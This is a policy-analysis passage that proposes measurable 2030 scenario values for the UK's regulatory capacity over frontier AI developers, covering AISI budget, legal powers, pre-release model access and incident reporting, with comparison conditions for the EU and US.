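A stranger should be able to check a scenario value on a stated date. These three values are for the UK on 31 December 2030, with the score for each condition in brackets.

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | AISI's 2030/31 budget is between $50m and $100m (2) | The budget is at least $100m, with at least 100 technical staff (3) | As in the middle value (3) |
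| Legal powers | No AI law lets a public body demand a developer's documents (1) | Such a law is in force (2) | A regulator can also test models, order changes, stop a release and fine a developer for refusing (3) |
| Access | During 2030, only one leading developer shared a model before release (1) | At least two did so voluntarily (2) | The law guaranteed access, and a public body used it during 2030 (3) |
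| Information | Developers report voluntarily (1) | Developers report voluntarily (1) | Developers must report large training runs and serious incidents, or face penalties (3) |
| Leverage | No leading developer's parent company is in the UK (1) | As in the low value (1) | As in the low value (1) |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 13 |

The low value requires only that the budget keep its 2026 score and that two of the three developers stop sharing models early, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The score would be close to the middle value if the cyber bill gave officials a power over developers and AISI kept its extra money. That money is not assured, because AISI's published annual budgets stop in March 2030, nine months before the scoring date.

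The high value resembles a proposal already before ministers. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator separate from AISI (Society for Computers & Law, *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). The regulator could pause risky training, prohibit deployment and suspend services. The weaknesses the committee wants fixed include the lack of statutory access to models and of mandatory incident reporting.

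This value may also have a drawback that the scores would not reflect. Smith cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US, and blames regulation. If that is right, a UK that scores 13 might wait longer for the models its cyber defenders want. The author should make that delay a separate variable, so that readers can combine a powerful regulator with a short or long wait.

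Each value should come with an earlier date when readers can check whether it is still possible. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and could enforce its rules for frontier models 26 months later. At the same speed, Parliament would have to pass a British law by October 2028 for its powers to be usable at the end of 2030. If no bill has passed by October 2028, the author should lower the high value.

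For the EU, the most useful condition concerns access, for example "by 31 December 2028, the AI Office has named at least one frontier model that it evaluated before release". For the US, it concerns money and permanence: "Congress has appropriated at least $50 million for the federal testing body for fiscal year 2030, and a statute sets out the body's functions". An author could define the low value for the US as the body publishing no assessment of an American frontier model during 2030. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the body is not publishing such assessments now.
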